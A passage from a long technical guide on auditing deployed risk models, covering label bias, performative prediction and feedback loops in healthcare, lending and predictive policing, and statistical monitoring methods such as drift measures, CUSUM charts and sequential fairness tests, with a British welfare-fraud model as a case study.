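Doctors had corrected little of the bias. They could choose whom to enrol from the patients the model had flagged, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

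### Arrests instead of crimes

Criminal-risk models have a similar problem, because police and courts record arrests and convictions, and many crimes lead to neither. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 100 out of 1,000 people commit a theft. Police patrol the second neighbourhood more heavily and catch 60% of its thieves, compared with 30% in the first. The table compares a model that correctly predicts arrests with one that correctly predicts thefts.

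| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| People who steal | 10% | 10% |
| People arrested for theft | 3% | 6% |
| Prediction of the arrest model | 3% | 6% |
| Prediction of the theft model | 10% | 10% |

The first model passes a back-test against arrests, although it rates people in the second neighbourhood as twice as risky for no good reason. The theft model fails the same test because it appears to overstate the risk in both places.

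Adding information can make this worse. If the arrest model had no data on where people lived, it would predict 4.5% for everyone. It would predict arrests less accurately, but it would no longer rank one neighbourhood's residents above the other's. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that irrelevant data does no harm, so developers should give a risk model all the data they have. That view is much safer when the label measures what the developer cares about.

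### What a paired-input test would have caught

The health-care model did not use race as an input, so it would have passed a paired-input test with a flip rate of zero. It would also have passed a back-test by race if the outcome used was cost.

If the developer had included race as an input, the model could have learned to lower Black patients' scores to match their lower costs, and a paired-input test might have caught this. But the developer could then have deleted that input and left past spending as a proxy.

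In a causal counterfactual test, the auditor could also have changed the patient's past spending to what a White patient with the same illnesses would have cost, but this would have required data on patients' health as well as their bills. With those data, it is simpler to compare the health of Black and White patients who have the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should name whatever a model uses as a stand-in for its real goal, and record who chose it and what the alternatives were. Otherwise, they say, the audit may certify an unequal policy that somebody chose before it began. An auditor can also repeat the back-test with labels the developer did not choose. If the model looks fair when the label is cost but unfair when it is health, the auditor has to decide which of the two the programme is for.

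The alternative labels also have faults. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so it probably understates illness among people who have trouble getting care. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also used blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Those measurements depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

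## When predictions change the outcomes

Even a complete and accurate label can mislead an auditor if the model's prediction affected the outcome. Suppose a hospital model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a serious infection. Doctors see the predictions and give all 100 a preventive treatment that halves the risk, and 20 fall ill. The model correctly predicted the risk without treatment, and 20 people stayed well because doctors acted on its predictions. But a back-test that compares the 40 predicted infections with the 20 actual ones would make the model appear to have overstated the risk by a factor of two.

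Retraining after this false alarm can harm patients. The new model, trained on the hospital's latest records, predicts a 20% risk for such patients. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, they stop treating this group, and 40 of the next 100 fall ill. A model retrained on those records predicts 40% again, and doctors resume treatment. The hospital could keep alternating like this, with 20 avoidable infections in every second group of 100 patients.

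Performativity can also make a harmful model look accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a high interest rate that pushes borrowers into default. Suppose 14% of a group would default at the normal rate. The model predicts 20%, the bank raises the rate, and 20% default. The back-test shows no error, even though the higher rate caused three in ten of the defaults. Refusing a loan can have the same effect. If a lender turns down a small firm because a model predicts insolvency, the firm may run out of cash without the loan.

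### How a decision gets back into the data

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) summarises Pagan and colleagues' classification of feedback loops. The table applies three of these loops to lending.

| What the decision changes | Example | Problem for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default | The prediction helped to cause the label |
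| The training data | A lender sees repayments only from people it approved | The back-test and the next model leave out everyone else |
| The person | An applicant who can't get a car loan loses a job that requires a car | Her next application shows a lower income |

Several feedback loops can operate at once. The loop in which a decision changes the person's circumstances is the hardest to detect with either back-testing or counterfactual testing. If past refusals lowered one group's incomes, a model that uses income may predict that group's defaults accurately and so pass a back-test. A paired-input test would also miss the problem because it would leave the incomes unchanged. A causal counterfactual test would detect it only if the auditor's causal model included the effect of earlier refusals.

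People may also change their own data on purpose. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who exaggerates symptoms before going home because they know the hospital gives "high-risk" patients extra follow-up care.

### Stable points

Developers usually assume that their data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead treat the distribution as a function of the deployed model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using that model. The model's "performative risk" is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

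PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Retraining does not minimise this quantity directly. It takes the data that the current model produced and finds the best model for those data:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(current))

A model is at a stable point if retraining returns the same model. The hospital with the 30% threshold has no stable point, because a prediction of 40% leads to 20% and a prediction of 20% leads to 40%.

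Suppose instead that doctors treat all patients when the predicted risk is 40%, half of them when it is 20% and none when it is zero. For a prediction of p, the infection rate is then 40% − p/2. Successive models predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and eventually settle at 26.7%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but doctors are treating only two-thirds of the patients, and about 27 in 100 become infected, compared with 20 if doctors treated everyone.

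In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data from a stable point never contradict the model. They trace the idea to economists of the 1950s, who asked whether a published forecast could still come true if people reacted to it. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will come true if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The hospital's threshold creates such a jump at 30%.

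Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example of gradual treatment, each round halves the distance. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never converge.

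A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one either. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same can happen on a video site. Suppose 70% of one group of viewers and 30% of another would watch a certain video if the site made no predictions. The site displays the video more prominently to people it expects to watch, so for each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual rate rises or falls by a fifth of a point. The table shows the results for the 70% group; those for the other group mirror them.

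| Model | Predicted to watch | Actually watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the site used predictions | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest possible error after deployment | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The most accurate model makes exaggerated predictions, which are badly calibrated but push viewers towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. An auditor who sees a model's error fall after release should therefore check whether the model has learned more about people's behaviour or has changed it.

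### Retraining only on approved applicants

Selective labels can cause retraining to make a model worse even if nobody reacts to its predictions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example that amounts to the following. A lender has 1,000 applicants, 100 homeowners and 900 renters, and all of them would repay. Its model has one adjustable weight, which cannot be negative. Raising the weight lowers the predicted risk of default for homeowners and raises it for renters. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the best weight would be zero. But if the lender starts with any positive weight, it rejects the renters and sees only the homeowners' repayments. Retraining on those loans pushes the weight to its maximum, where the model assigns the 900 renters the highest default risk it can, even though they would all repay.

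The example is extreme, partly because the model cannot raise everyone's score at once. It shows how far from the stable solution retraining can end up, but not the typical distance.

As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues have the lender set a lower and an upper limit on each refused applicant's chance of repaying, then train the model against the worst case within those limits. This keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable one. For a common type of scoring model, the largest possible error from one round of retraining is proportional to the share of applicants refused times the average gap between their limits. In the paper's lending experiments, the method's results came close to those of retraining with every outcome known. The guarantee holds only if the true chances lie within the limits. A lender can set those limits much better if it has approved some applicants at random.

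### Patrols that find the crime they look for

Police software made feedback loops widely known. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, used the type, place and time of past crimes to choose small areas for officers to patrol, usually 500 by 500 feet. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use in Oakland, California, with police data on drug crimes from 2010. They compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public-health data. When the simulated patrols found extra crimes in the places the software had chosen, the software kept sending patrols back there. Lum's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, points out in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this would happen even if the original records were representative.

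*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop mathematically. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in another. Each day, an officer patrols one area, chosen at random in proportion to its recorded crimes. A fair division would send 47.6% of patrols to the quieter area. But if the records contain only what the officer finds, the busier area eventually gets every patrol, because each visit there is slightly more likely to add a record than a visit to the quieter area, and each record makes another visit more likely.

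Real systems also use residents' crime reports, which do not depend on where the officer went. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the same two areas.

| Weight on crimes that patrols find | Weight on crimes that residents report | Long-run share of patrols in the quieter area |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 46% |
| 0% | 100% | 48% |

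Residents' reports of crimes weaken the loop considerably but do not remove it. The formula also assumes that residents of both areas report them equally reliably, which is doubtful.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive software with traditional "hot spots" policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime is highest. The study used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days. Both approaches produced feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, unlike in the Oakland simulation.

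### Evidence from real patrols

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but arrests per crime were similar or lower.

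This experiment shows the immediate effect on arrests better than a simulation does, but it provides little evidence about feedback. The maps alternated at random, so any feedback loop that built up over several months would have affected the crime records behind both. The algorithm also used reports of burglary and car crime, whereas the Oakland simulation used drug offences, which police often discover themselves. Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol.

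*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) measured how patrols affected the outcomes. In November 2019, the police in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people added burglaries to the crimes that PredPol used to choose its areas. The software continued to calculate areas from the old set of crimes but no longer showed them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare areas that officers were shown with similar areas that the software had chosen but withheld.

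Showing an area to officers prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 areas. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence for this is weaker. Patrols can therefore make a robbery prediction look wrong by deterring the robber, or make a traffic prediction look right by catching more drivers. Arrests for serious violent crime fell significantly only for White people, and traffic arrests of Black people seemed to rise.

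### Varying predictions at random

Auditors cannot detect performativity by comparing people who received high predictions with people who received low ones, because a model that works at all gives high predictions to people who were already at greater risk. A silent test, like those that hospitals ran on the sepsis models, shows only how accurate the predictions are when nobody acts on them.

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that such data cannot be used to determine how accurate a forecast will be once people act on it, and that the ranking of two models can reverse. In a simple version of Schmitt's financial example, a bold model predicts the full expected change in a price and a cautious one predicts a quarter of it. If nobody trades on the forecasts, the average squared error is 0.25 for the bold model and 0.81 for the cautious one. If traders follow each model heavily enough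 to push the price back by the predicted amount, the errors are 1.25 and 0.50.

Random variation gets around this. In July 2026, Gower-Winter and Krempl, in *Actions Have Consequences*, proposed a test in which each person gets a prediction of "yes" or "no" at random. The two groups are then alike on average, so a difference in their outcomes must come from the predictions. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in the two groups, the number of people needed in each is:

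N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

This formula gives 41 patients per group for infection rates of 40% and 20%, and about 1,880 per group for rates of 12% and 10%. Both numbers are too low for a reliable test, because at these sizes an average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires roughly twice as many patients.

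Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's section. The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. Position on a page is also a rather loose proxy for a prediction.

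The test can miss effects that cancel out, for example if a "high-risk" label helps younger patients and harms older ones. It also requires somebody to act on random predictions, which few hospitals would accept.

In a milder version, doctors see the real prediction for most patients, but it is hidden for a random tenth. This measures the effect of showing the prediction, which differs from the effect of treatment because doctors will treat some patients without seeing a prediction. If they treat 30% of the patients in the hidden group, 34% of the whole group will fall ill, even if the model's 40% is exactly right for untreated patients.

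### Estimating what would have happened without treatment

The simplest way to remove the effect of treatment is to drop the cases that received it. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) did this for Geolitica's crime predictions in Plainfield, New Jersey. A patrol might have prevented the predicted crime, so the reporters left out every prediction that coincided with a police visit. Of the remaining 23,631 predictions, those for robbery and aggravated assault were right 0.6% of the time, and those for burglary 0.1%. The exclusion hardly mattered, because the police had rarely used the software and only 129 predictions coincided with a visit.

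In a hospital, dropping the treated patients can badly distort the result. Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 40%, and 600 of them are frail. Doctors treat 90% of the frail patients and half of the others, and treatment again halves the risk.

| | Frail | Not frail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Untreated patients | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Infections among the untreated | 30 | 50 | 80 |
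| Infections if nobody had treatment | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Across all 1,000 patients, 24% fall ill. Among the untreated, the rate is 80 out of 260, or 31%, so the model still seems to overpredict. But few frail patients went untreated, so each of them has to represent ten patients, while each of the other untreated patients represents two. With these inverse-probability weights, the estimate is 400 infections per 1,000 patients without treatment, which equals the model's prediction.

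*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) extends this approach to squared error, the AUROC and calibration. An auditor can also model the expected prediction error for each kind of untreated patient and average it over all patients, or combine both methods. The audited model does not have to be correct or use every fact that influenced treatment. In the example, the auditor needs to know who was frail even if the model does not use frailty.

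The approach depends on the same two conditions as the weights for refused loans. The records must contain everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome, and every kind of patient must have had some chance of going untreated. A successful model can undermine the second condition, because auditors have fewer exceptions to study when doctors follow the model more consistently. "Treatment" must also mean the same thing throughout the records. If some patients got a full course of a drug and others a single dose, the estimate has no clear meaning.

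The same weights can help retrain the model. If the hospital wants to know who needs treatment, the new model should predict the risk without treatment, which would stop the alternation between treating and not treating. If the hospital instead wants to know how many beds it will need, the model should predict the risk under current care, and the original back-test was appropriate.

### Comparing places and dates

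A hospital group can introduce a model at some sites before others. Suppose the infection rate among high-risk patients falls from 40% to 24% at a hospital that starts using the model, and from 40% to 36% at a similar one that doesn't. The auditor would attribute 12 percentage points of the drop to the model, assuming the rate would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both hospitals. Choosing at random which sites go first makes that assumption much safer. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) discusses a comparable plan for Germany's public employment service, which could try a model in randomly selected job centres or only in those in Bavaria. Results from Bavaria alone might not hold in regions with fewer jobs.

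A small pilot can also miss effects that appear only when everybody uses the model. For example, a road stays quiet if a navigation app predicts light traffic there and sends a few hundred test users, but the same prediction causes a jam if the app sends every driver in the region.

Auditors can also compare cases just above and just below the threshold. Jabri did this with areas that narrowly made or missed PredPol's list, and again found that patrols reduced serious crime. A hospital could likewise compare patients whose predicted risk is 31% with those at 29%, who are nearly identical but get different care. This works only if doctors follow the threshold fairly closely, and it doesn't estimate the effect of care on patients with much higher or lower risk.

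### When withholding is unacceptable

A hospital should not withhold a treatment it knows works, or a warning that a patient may soon die, to get cleaner data. Random assignment is easier to defend when nobody knows whether acting on the predictions helps, or when a programme has fewer places than eligible patients. In the second case, the hospital could draw lots among patients with similar risks. It could also randomise between two acceptable responses, such as a phone call and a home visit, although this would measure only the difference between their effects.

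If none of this is possible, an auditor can use earlier trials of the treatment. Suppose trials show that it reduces infections by between 40% and 60%. The 20 infections among the hospital's 100 treated patients then imply that between 33 and 50 would have been infected without it. A prediction of 40 falls within that range, but 60 is too high. This assumes that the treatment works as well for these patients as it did in the trials.

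Gower-Winter and Krempl argue that it may be inappropriate to deploy a model if its predictions may subtly affect people, testing for that effect would be too costly or unethical, and no other method can detect it. Methods that rely on existing records usually need even more data than a randomised test.

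## Running both tests as continuous monitoring

A lender that tests its model once a year could use a faulty version for months before anyone notices. Under a monitoring programme, the lender runs paired-input tests, back-tests and some quicker checks on a schedule, and decides in advance who acts on each result. Such programmes are far from universal. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for surveillance after release in only 9% of AI health-care tools registered with the FDA, the American medical regulator.

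### A schedule for the loan model

Suppose the lender now also uses an outside vendor's language model, which reads applicants' explanations of their late payments and passes a rating to the credit model. The explanations contain names and pronouns, so an auditor can run a paired-input test even though the credit model has no field for race or sex. A reasonable schedule might look like this:

| Check | When it runs | Who sees the result | What triggers action |
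|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-input test | Before any change of model, prompt or vendor version, and every month | The team that approves releases | The 90% interval for the net gap extends beyond one point: hold the release |
| Input drift | Weekly | Data engineers | A drift measure passes its limit: check the data |
| Missed first payments | Monthly | Credit analysts | The rate passes its limit: examine recent loans by group |
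| Back-test by group | Monthly, on loans that have just turned a year old | Credit analysts and a risk committee | A control chart passes its limit: open an investigation |
| Back-test on random approvals | Yearly | Risk committee | Refused applicants default much less than predicted: review the threshold |

The paired-input test can start immediately because it needs no outcomes. Vendors sometimes update a model without notice, so the lender can also rerun a small fixed set of applications every night and look for a sudden change in the ratings. If the lender has access to the models' internals, it could also compute a sensitivity score for each live prediction, as Maughan and colleagues propose.

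Besides the inputs, scores and decisions, the log should include the prompt, the vendor's version number, the loan terms and any time a loan officer overruled the model. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a logging standard that a hospital in Bern used with a model for intensive-care patients. The hospital stored pointers to cells in its database instead of copying the inputs, so that it would have to change its systems less. An auditor can rebuild the original inputs from these pointers only if the database keeps the old values when staff correct them. The Bern software also silences further alarms for a while after each one. The log has to show this, or an auditor could mistake the silence for a low score.

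### Warnings that arrive before the defaults

Many lenders measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). They sort an input into bins and compare each bin's share of recent applicants (a) with its share in an earlier reference period (e):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If the share of applicants with short credit histories rises from 10% to 30%, the PSI is 0.27. Under a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.2 is a significant shift.

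In small samples, chance alone can produce a high PSI. With ten bins and a large reference sample, the PSI for n applicants averages roughly 9/n when nothing has changed, or 0.18 for 50 applicants. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 inputs and no real drift. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 records it did so on 29 days, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on fewer than two.

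The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than half a day of false alarms at every sample size. It also detected large shifts in people's ages on up to 90% of days. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, gave few false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts. Singh says a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it.

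Even a real shift in the inputs may be harmless. More applicants with short histories will not make the model less accurate if it already predicts their defaults well. It is worse when the inputs stay the same but their relation to defaults changes. If rents rise, for example, the same income supports less debt, and more borrowers default although the applications look the same. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) introduced both kinds of change into a fraud-research dataset of about 590,000 transactions. A combination of drift measures caught every change that affected the inputs but missed those that affected only the relation between the inputs and fraud.

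In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. Monitors on its 22 inputs gave scattered alerts both before and after the drift began, and these were unrelated to the drift's size. A widely used open-source method instead estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities, but Solozobov points out that this works only while the model is calibrated. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues propose monitoring disagreement between predictive models in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025). They found that this gave few false alarms when a shift was harmless.

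According to *Credit Scores* (2024), early outcomes are closer to what the lender cares about and arrive much sooner than the two-year outcomes that conventional credit scores predict. *JevRisk* (2026) builds warning signs from European banking guidelines, which give 5 to 30 days past due as an example of early arrears.

But borrowers in arrears often catch up. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 borrowers miss their first payment and 24 of them default within the year, as do 96 of the others. The early sign is then wrong for 16 of the 40 borrowers and misses 80% of all defaults. The monthly rate of missed first payments can also mislead. A fault in the lender's payment system could double it without causing any defaults, while job losses six months into the loans would not affect it. Even a default under the usual 90-day definition is not final. *Simulation-based optimisation of the timing of loan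 recovery across different portfolios* (2020) notes that a loan can "cure" from default when the borrower repays the arrears.

Drift measures and early outcomes are therefore good reasons to look at the data, but poor reasons to retrain a model.

### Looking every month

If an auditor runs one test a month at the 5% level on a model with nothing wrong with it, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, assuming the tests are independent. With two groups to test, it is 71%. For one group, a Bonferroni correction would lower the yearly figure to about 5% by testing each month at the 0.42% level, but it would make small, lasting problems harder to detect.

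Factories faced the same difficulty with repeated quality checks and used control charts to deal with it. Suppose 500 loans turn a year old each month and the model predicts a 12% default rate, or 60 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is about 7.3. A simple control chart raises an alarm when a month's defaults are more than three standard deviations above the prediction, or at least 82 in this case. If the model is accurate, a false alarm occurs about once in 37 years.

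This chart is slow to detect modest changes. If the true default rate rises to 14%, an average month has 70 defaults, and the chart takes about 14 months to raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + defaults − 65)

The auditor subtracts 65 because it is halfway between the 60 defaults the model predicts and the 70 the auditor wants to detect. The total never falls below zero, so a run of months with few defaults cannot offset a later rise. In this example, the chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 25. The default rate rises to 14% in month 5.

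| Month | Defaults | Defaults − 65 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 66 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 54 | −11 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 71 | +6 | 6 |
| 6 | 68 | +3 | 9 |
| 7 | 74 | +9 | 18 |
| 8 | 63 | −2 | 16 |
| 9 | 73 | +8 | 24 |
| 10 | 69 | +4 | 28 (alarm) |

No single month came near 82. On average, this chart detects the change in about six months and gives a false alarm about once in 40 years. It is much faster than the simple chart, with a similar false alarm rate. The loans in month 5 were already a year old, so the alarm still comes almost a year and a half after the lender made the first affected loans.

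The simple chart is still useful for sudden, large changes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model used across American veterans' hospitals, and treated the pandemic years separately as a period of sudden drift. Running both charts covers both minor and sudden drift, but produces more false alarms than running either one alone.

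Both limits are too tight if borrowers default together. With the asset correlation of 0.05 used earlier, the standard deviation would be about 24 defaults instead of 7.3, and a mild downturn could set off either chart. The lender can widen the limits or chart the difference between two groups' prediction errors, which a general downturn affects less. Charting prediction errors can also reveal a loss of calibration, which *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI, found was consistently an early sign of failure. The study recommends checking calibration regularly instead of relying on the AUROC.

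### Tests that can stop at any time

A control chart limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually produce one. An auditor accusing a lender of unfairness may need a stronger guarantee. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that the auditor can check after every applicant and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the model favours group A. Each round takes one random applicant from each group and multiplies the stake by:

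1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B)

The auditor chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the decisions. With λ = 0.4, the stake grows by 40% if the lender approves only the applicant from group A, shrinks by 40% if it approves only the one from group B, and otherwise stays the same. If the approval rates are equal, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the stake will ever reach 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore stop and report a difference as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the lender approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B, reaching 20 takes about 75 rounds.

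In practice the auditor does not know the best bet, so Chugg and colleagues use a rule that starts with no bet and adjusts λ based on earlier results. A negative λ bets on group B. To allow for a tolerable gap, the auditor subtracts it from each difference, runs one game in each direction, and stops if either stake reaches 40. To test equal opportunity, the auditor uses only applicants who repaid, and so has to wait for the outcomes.

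The researchers compared their betting test with ordinary tests repeated on each new batch of data from credit, census and insurance records. Without correction, the repeated tests were sometimes faster, but only when they wrongly flagged a fair model as unfair more than half the time. With a correction that halved the significance level after each batch, they were usually slower than the betting test. The betting test can miss a brief gap, and a stake of 20 does not measure the size of the gap.

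### What to monitor when treatment changes the outcome

A chart of raw outcomes can mislead if people act on the predictions. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) study a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, with and without a follow-up appointment. Follow-up prevents some of these returns, so accurate warnings can look like false alarms.

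They compared three things a hospital could monitor:

- the average share of positive and negative predictions that are correct
- the same shares within chosen groups of patients
- whether the predicted risks are more extreme than the real risks in any group

For each of these, they simulated data from ordinary care, in which doctors mostly followed the model, and from a trial that partly randomised follow-up. They set the CUSUM limits so that the chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients was at most 10%, and made the model less accurate from patient 500 onwards.

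A chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, partly because the accuracy of the warnings seemed to drop as soon as doctors began using the model. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, checking for overly extreme predictions was consistently the best at detecting the change. This check compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment that patient received, so it doesn't need inverse-probability weights, which become unstable when nearly everyone with a given risk gets the same care.

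Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients who received follow-up, because ordinary care provided fewer such cases, but slowed it when the change affected other patients. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for extreme predictions with ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model. The records must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. An alarm may also mean the model was badly calibrated for some group from the start. Every simulation included a real deterioration, so the comparison mainly shows how quickly the methods detect one.

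The lender could similarly have its model predict each borrower's risk of default at each interest rate, then compare her outcome with the prediction for the rate she paid.

### From an alarm to a decision

When the chart raises its alarm in month 10, the lender should first check the data and confirm that the old model version still reproduces the logged scores. A duplicated payment file or a changed definition of default can trigger the same alarm as a failing model.

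If the data are sound, the next step is to find where the errors are. From month 5 to month 10 there were 418 defaults, 58 more than predicted. Suppose the errors divide like this:

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 600 | 84 | 134 |
| Longer credit history | 2,400 | 276 | 284 |

Borrowers with short histories account for 50 of the 58. An analyst who searches enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance, so the lender should check this pattern on loans not used in the search.

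If the model still ranks these borrowers correctly, the lender can recalibrate it by raising their predicted risks. Raising their average from 14% to about 22% would also raise a prediction of 10% to about 16%, above the lender's 15% threshold, so recalibration can lead to many more refusals. If short histories are more common among young people or recent immigrants, those groups will receive most of the additional refusals, so the lender has to compare approval rates between groups again as well as check accuracy.

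If the model no longer ranks borrowers correctly, recalibration will not help and the lender has to retrain it. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review of tools for diabetic kidney disease, recommends a similar order, from simple recalibration to full retraining. Changing the threshold makes sense when the predictions are right but the lender wants to take more or less risk. Going back to the previous version makes sense when a recent release caused the fault, but not when the borrowers have changed, because the older model will probably be wrong about them too.

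Sometimes the lender should stop using the model while investigating. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, and retraining only after finding the cause. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* predicts that some models will deteriorate beyond repair.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a system that automatically chooses whether to retrain a model, raise an alert or roll the model back, with mixed results. On all five data streams with planted changes, the system retrained less often before the change than a simpler rule did, but it matched or beat that rule's overall performance on only one.

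Whatever the lender changes, it needs fresh cases for the retest. It can immediately run new paired-input tests and score applicants with both the old and new models, without using the new model's scores in decisions. The full back-test has to wait for loans that nobody used to diagnose or repair the fault.

### A British monitoring programme

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published results from a programme of this kind. People who claim Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A model flags requests with a high risk of fraud, and an official decides whether to pay. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged requests from each group and how often officials then refused those flagged requests. DWP counts each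 refusal as a correct referral.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats it as a good sign when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. By that standard, it was satisfied with the results for couples and for people who reported an illness, but not with those for older claimants and non-UK nationals. It decided to keep using the model, retrain it and repeat the analysis.

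The rule is questionable. If a model's scores mean the same thing for everyone, the share of correct referrals should be similar across groups, however many people it flags in each. The 0.97 for non-UK nationals is consistent with this, but the 0.24 for couples means that officials refused flagged couples only about a quarter as often as flagged single people. The alarm about claimants aged 55 to 65 is justified on either reading.

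Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis in February 2024 had already found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. At one stage, DWP was running a fairness analysis every week because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Frequent checks do not remove a disparity by themselves, but DWP's technical record for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, now lists disparities in a fairness assessment as a trigger for retraining, along with a significant drop in performance.

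Missing data limited the programme. Age was the only protected characteristic DWP could analyse, because too few claimants had answered the questions about race, disability and the others. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), the department's most senior official told Parliament that it also has no exact figure for the share of all requests that are fraudulent, because it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure it.

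### How monitoring can spoil its own results

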